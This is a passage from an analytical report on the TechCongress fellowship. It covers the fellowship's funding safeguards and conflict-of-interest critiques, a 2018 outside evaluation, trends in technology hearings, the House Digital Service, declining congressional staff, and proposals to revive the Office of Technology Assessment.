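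The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Placing fellows with both parties does not really answer the criticism, because the dispute was about which AI risks deserve attention, and both parties are divided on that.

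Politico's December article was about the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting AAAS's AI fellows while Congress considered how to regulate those companies. All six fellows worked in the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists their hosts as the Banking Committee and Sens. Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. All of these except Kelly have also hosted TechCongress fellows, so the two programs serve much the same offices.

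TechCongress says in its profile on a jobs site that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, that no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget, and that funders have no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. It also takes no positions on policy.

The ban on corporate money would rule out the AAAS arrangement but not Open Philanthropy's, since foundations are not corporations, even when their money comes from a technology fortune. The 20 percent limit is the more relevant safeguard for foundation money, but outsiders need to know TechCongress's budget to check it. The Knight Foundation's $2.5 million, for instance, would average $500,000 a year over five years, which is within the limit only if TechCongress spends at least $2.5 million a year. Stipends for the 2026 class come to about $1.2 million at the advertised rates, and staff and other costs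 could well bring the total to $2.5 million.

Funding rules also can't remove every possible conflict of interest, because they don't cover a fellow's previous employer. One 2025 fellow came from Instagram and worked on privacy and antitrust for Sen. Amy Klobuchar. That isn't improper, and recent industry experience is much of what makes a technologist useful.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objects more broadly that Congress barely enforces its rules against conflicts of interest. Senate fellows may not work on issues that affect whoever is paying them, and they must disclose the source and amount of their pay. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 Senate disclosure reports from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14 percent left out the source. Many fellows filed nothing, and of 230 Senate placements in the AAAS directory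 between 2008 and 2018, only 30 percent had both required forms on file.

In one of POGO's examples of the danger, the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on a bill with nuclear provisions that the society supported. POGO did not accuse the society of planting him there, and the bill never became law. But Reinke was useful because he knew about nuclear energy, the same subject that gave his sponsor an interest in the bill. Any program that sends experts to work on their own subject will face this risk. TechCongress avoids the worst of it by having no policy agenda of its own.

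Such a case would have been hard to find in the House. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton told the committee on modernizing Congress that the House kept no records of its fellows. He asked for House disclosure rules like the Senate's, for both chambers to put the forms online, and for a one-year ban on former fellows lobbying the offices where they had served. He did not want to abolish fellowships, and POGO had run one itself.

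Moore, who testified to the same committee in 2021, asked for nearly the same things. He supported the one-year lobbying ban and proposed a public register of every fellow paid from outside, listing the office, the amount, the original source of the money and any organization it passed through. The register would have covered TechCongress's own donors and required more disclosure than the Senate's forms, which let a fellow name the organization that runs the program and leave out the companies behind it.

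## What evaluations and staffing data say about lasting capacity

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, by the consultant David Shorr, appears to be the only outside evaluation of TechCongress. It dates from 2018, when the organization had placed 13 fellows. TechCongress commissioned it with money from the Ford Foundation, one of its early funders, and calls it independent. TechCongress released its own impact report in 2025, but no outside evaluation appears to cover the roughly nine in ten fellows who started after Shorr finished.

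### The 2018 evaluation

Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staffers who had supervised them. Five of the fellows came from the first two classes, and the other five were in the third month of their fellowships. He asked each fellow what tools they used to act on an issue.

| Tool | Fellows who used it |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
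| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioned studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

The figure for bills is low partly because half the fellows had barely started. Letters are also much easier to learn to write. Fellows disagreed about whether letters were worth writing. One thought they shamed recipients into acting, and another thought an office that really cared about something should legislate.

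Companies and interest groups constantly meet with congressional offices, and both fellows and supervisors said it helped to have someone in those meetings who could tell when a visitor's technical claims were wrong. Of everything in the evaluation, this comes closest to Moore's reason for creating the fellowship.

In *Our first three years*, his summary for TechCongress, Shorr emphasizes that fellows could take on real responsibility within a month or two if they paid attention to how the office worked. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another filled in for a colleague who had left. A third admitted to creating extra work at first, because colleagues had to fix what the fellow produced.

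Moore's later argument for keeping fellows relies on a long learning curve, but if fellows are useful by March, a single year is worth more than his arithmetic implies. Fellows also spoke of hitting their stride after about a year, so he may still be right that the second year is better, though nothing in the interviews suggests that it is three times better.

One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted that engineering had much to do with success, saying, "I'm an activist more than a technologist." The fellow argued that the useful skill was breaking a problem into pieces that Congress could deal with, and that most deep expertise went unused. Another fellow's experience suggests that expertise matters more than this. He disagreed with two other fellows on a subject he knew well, which made him wary of advising on subjects he didn't know. The first fellow conceded that too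 few technologists had a background in advocacy to fill a program. Shorr suggested recruiting one or two people with policy experience for each class to help the rest.

If the activist is even partly right, conversion matters more, because newcomers learn political judgment on the job and take it with them when they leave. Congress could then also get some of the same benefit by teaching technology to its existing staff.

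The evaluation has serious limits. It discloses the main one, that it "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness," and it treats the program's success as evident from its placements, its reputation, satisfied participants and two hires. TechCongress kept the suggested corrections confidential in a separate report. Everyone Shorr interviewed had been a fellow or had supervised one, and the three fellows from 2017 included both whom Congress had hired. He did not interview any office that had decided against taking a fellow.

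That last gap matters for the theory that fellows create demand for technologists. Seven of the ten placements came about because of the member's committee assignments, so most of these offices already had technology issues to deal with. They might have eventually hired technologists without first hosting a fellow at no cost.

### The hearings since Zuckerberg

The 2023 case study by the Siegel Family Endowment, a TechCongress funder, quotes only Moore. He offers different evidence there, saying that Congress now pays more attention to technology and handles it better. By his count, the Senate Judiciary Committee held four technology hearings in the two years before Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in April 2018, and had already held 11 in the Congress that began in January 2023.

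The raw counts understate the increase because the second period was shorter. Four hearings in 24 months is one every six months, while 11 by the autumn of 2023 is more than one a month, or about seven times the earlier rate. Moore does not say what he counted as a technology hearing, and nobody seems to have checked his figures or made the same count for other committees. Still, a few doubtful cases are unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

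It is unclear whether fellows caused the change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring every committee with a plausible claim to jurisdiction over AI wanted a hearing on it. Republicans had also controlled the Senate before the Zuckerberg hearing, while Democrats controlled it in 2023. Fellows and supervisors had told Shorr that Democrats tended to press companies harder and Republicans were tougher on government agencies, so a Democratic majority would probably have called in more technology executives even without the fellows.

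*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on the views of more than 140 people in and around Congress. It lists what drives members to seek out technical information, including new inventions, disasters, national security, economic competition, news coverage, lobbying and public attitudes. It presents fellows as a source of help once a member is already interested.

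One supervisor in the 2018 evaluation predicted that Congress would hire more technology experts as news coverage of technology grew, because politicians pursue topics in the news. On that view, news coverage produces both the hearings and the demand for fellows. That explanation fits Moore's numbers at least as well as his own does, particularly since committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and few fellows have worked for the Judiciary Committee.

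Moore also thinks the hearings got better. He found those with Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, in 2021 and Sam Altman in 2023 much more thoughtful than Zuckerberg's. But Haugen had come to help the senators and Altman told them he wanted regulation, and it is easier to have a thoughtful exchange with a cooperative witness than with one who is defending his company.

The July 2020 hearing of the House antitrust subcommittee is a fairer comparison, because Zuckerberg was again a witness and on the defensive. But the specific questions Lenhart remembers followed a year of collecting documents, which no senator had done before the 2018 hearing. That work probably contributed more to the improvement than one fellow did.

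Grading the questions members asked at the 2018 hearings would test the claim better than counting hearings. A fellow who helped prepare a member for those hearings told Shorr that the office had been an outlier in a disappointing ten hours. The transcripts and the names of the offices with fellows are public, so someone could remove the members' names, ask engineers to grade the questions, and see whether the offices with fellows did better. If they did, it could still be because the better-prepared offices were the ones that wanted fellows.

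### What Congress built for itself

The House Digital Service is the best example of technical capacity that outlasted a TechCongress fellowship. In March 2019, Democratic leader Steny Hoyer announced that he and his Republican counterpart, Kevin McCarthy, would create a team like the U.S. Digital Service, whose engineers and designers fix software in the executive branch. When the pandemic hit a year later, Congress still had no such team, and interns and staff were going from office to office collecting ink signatures on letters.

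TechCongress designed and launched the Congressional Digital Service pilot in less than six weeks. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress hosted the fellows and lent them to the Clerk's office, the House's information technology division and an office that advises on whistleblowers. Bogan, Prokop and colleagues (2022), in *The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report*, describe helping with electronic bill submission, digital signatures and the software offices use to handle constituents' requests. They note that House offices had started or accelerated many of these projects themselves.

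The select committee, like TechCongress, saw the pilot as a proof of concept, and it used the fellows to persuade the rest of the House. According to the record of a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the committee had already recommended a task force on a digital service and saw the pilot as a way of "demonstrating its worth."

In January 2022 the House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, announced a permanent digital services team. She planned to expand it over time and bring in fellows from federal agencies and the private sector (GovExec, *The Hill Gets Serious About Digital Services*, 2022). The team started work in the first quarter of that year, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *CAO Semiannual Report* (2022). It was still running in December 2025, when the Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations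 and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) described a group of member offices that regularly tests the team's tools.

TechCongress deserves some credit for this. But the House Digital Service builds and improves the House's own software and does not advise members on policy, so a legislative director with the question Moore had in 2013 would still have to look elsewhere for an answer.

Congress has also created a similar program, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Moore told the select committee in 2021 was "modeled on TechCongress." Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote it into the defense authorization law for 2020. It allows the Defense Department to place people with technical training in one-year jobs, either at the department or in congressional offices that work on defense. Those who go to Congress need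 at least three years' relevant experience, and the government pays them.

The law does not mention TechCongress, so the claim that it was the model is Moore's alone, though the resemblance is obvious. More importantly, the program's purpose under the law is to increase the number of technically trained national security professionals "employed by the Department." Congress may get good help for a year, but the program is meant to add employees at the Pentagon. The Pentagon also pays people who work for its overseers, which is at least as awkward as having a foundation pay them.

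The largest addition of permanent staff came through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, rather than through TechCongress. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, and Transformer reports that it has grown from 49 people to more than 100. That increase of over 50 compares with the 35 fellows whom TechCongress says Congress had hired by the end of 2025. The two groups aren't interchangeable, because GAO staff write assessments and don't work for individual members, but the GAO posts don't disappear when a member retires.

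Since January 3, 2026, House rules have limited a fellow to 12 months in any five-year period and required offices to file a signed agreement before their fellow can get an ID card. The Committee on House Administration adopted the rules after the House's Sergeant at Arms warned that not knowing who funds fellows "could create a significant vulnerability." When Shorr asked fellows and supervisors in 2018 about extending some fellowships to 18 or 24 months, they preferred extensions by mutual agreement to a longer standard term. House offices can no longer offer such extensions and must hire fellows or lose them after a year, which may slightly increase the share who become staff.

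### A smaller staff

Congress has far fewer experts than it used to. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service figures that Lenhart charted for Tech Policy Press. Most of the fall came between 1994 and 1995, when the total went from 1,947 to 1,258 after Republicans won the House on a promise to cut committee staff by a third.

| Year | House committee staff |
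|---|---|
| 1992 | 2,233 |
| 1994 | 1,947 |
| 1995 | 1,258 |
| 2015 | 1,255 |
| 2021 | 1,320 |
| 2023 | 1,170 |

Staffing was about the same in 2015, when Moore founded TechCongress, as it had been 20 years earlier. It then rose slightly before falling by 150 between 2021 and 2023, so TechCongress has not been working against a steady decline. The two-year loss is larger than the number of fellows TechCongress has ever placed, and most of those fellows stayed for a year or less.

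The figures cover all committee staff, including clerical staff, but exclude the Senate and personal offices. The decline extends beyond the House. Zach Graves, who has written on reviving Congress's technology office, told Harvard's Ash Center that committees had lost about 38 percent of their staff since 1989 and congressional support agencies about 40 percent. He also said offices had shifted their priorities from policy expertise toward communications and helping constituents.

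The fellowship's direct contribution is small by comparison. If all 35 of the fellows hired by the end of 2025 were still in Congress, they would make up about 1 percent of Moore's total of nearly 3,500 legislative staff. That could still matter if they were in influential positions, since a single committee staffer may draft a bill that affects an entire industry.

Personal offices have not specialized much either. The House's first personal staff job devoted only to AI appears to be one in Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, and it will be a fellowship. Moran told Irwin in October 2026 that in every other office, the person responsible for AI also covers other subjects. Several former fellows hold mixed portfolios like these, so an office without a full-time AI staffer may still have someone who understands AI. But 11 years of fellowships have not made the dedicated AI adviser a normal job in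 the House.

Personal staff get most of their technical help from committees, and the majority party hires most committee staff. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they will choose most of the House committees' experts starting in January. Some former fellows on Republican committee staffs may lose their jobs. Moore's arithmetic assumes a good technologist can stay for four years, but an election can end a committee job after two.

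### Permanent experts or more fellows

Lenhart wants Congress to rebuild its professional committee staff. She starts with a 1946 law that let each standing committee hire experts on its subject regardless of party. Now that committees have fewer of these experts, she says, an investigation often amounts to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media. Her criticism is relevant to TechCongress because the fellows in Shorr's sample used letters and hearings more than any other tools. A fellow can make a letter more accurate but can't replace the team that a thorough investigation needs.

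Others want to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for Congress until Republicans closed it in 1995. A board with equal numbers of legislators from each party approved its roughly 750 reports. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues that the office gave members a source of information other than the industry. He notes that six of the largest technology companies together now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. TechCongress has 15 fellows this year, compared with more than 350 lobbyists for those companies.

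The latest bill to revive the office, H.R. 10946, would rename it the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks. Rep. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it in late October 2026 with a Republican cosponsor, Jay Obernolte. Earlier versions did not pass, and this one had about two months left before the Congress ended. The bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Graves told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. A $6 million office would be a useful start but could not do the old one's job.

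One argument for fellowships is that they already exist. TechCongress can place another 15 people next January whatever Congress decides, while a revived office needs a law and an appropriation. In 2018 the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, listed expanding the fellowship as one way to build technical capacity in Congress. TechCongress reposted the passage as *American Action Forum* (2018).

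The Belfer Center makes a stronger argument, based on its finding that Congress already receives more advice than it can absorb and that members' own offices need people who can judge it. A central office would provide more good information, but a member would still need someone to pick out the few pages that matter and explain them before a vote. Fellows do that, and unlike a neutral office, they can also openly help one side.

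Fellowships could also supply people for permanent posts. The Belfer study points out that scientists with doctorates will not start as unpaid interns, the usual way into Congress, and recommends fellowships as one route to staff jobs. It credits TechCongress with showing the value of technologists and calls for more fellows, more permanent technical staff and a new support agency. Takano's bill would let the new office use scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year, an arrangement close to a fellowship.

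This is a good reply to the claim that Congress must choose between the two, but it only deals with recruitment. A fellow can't move into a job that doesn't exist, and when the number of jobs is fixed, hiring a technologist means not hiring someone else. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked Transformer why Congress should lean on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself." He thinks fellowships do some good, especially if people stay, but sees them as a sign of weakness. Congress sets its own budget, and the amounts are tiny by federal standards, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff, so few members want to campaign on hiring more.
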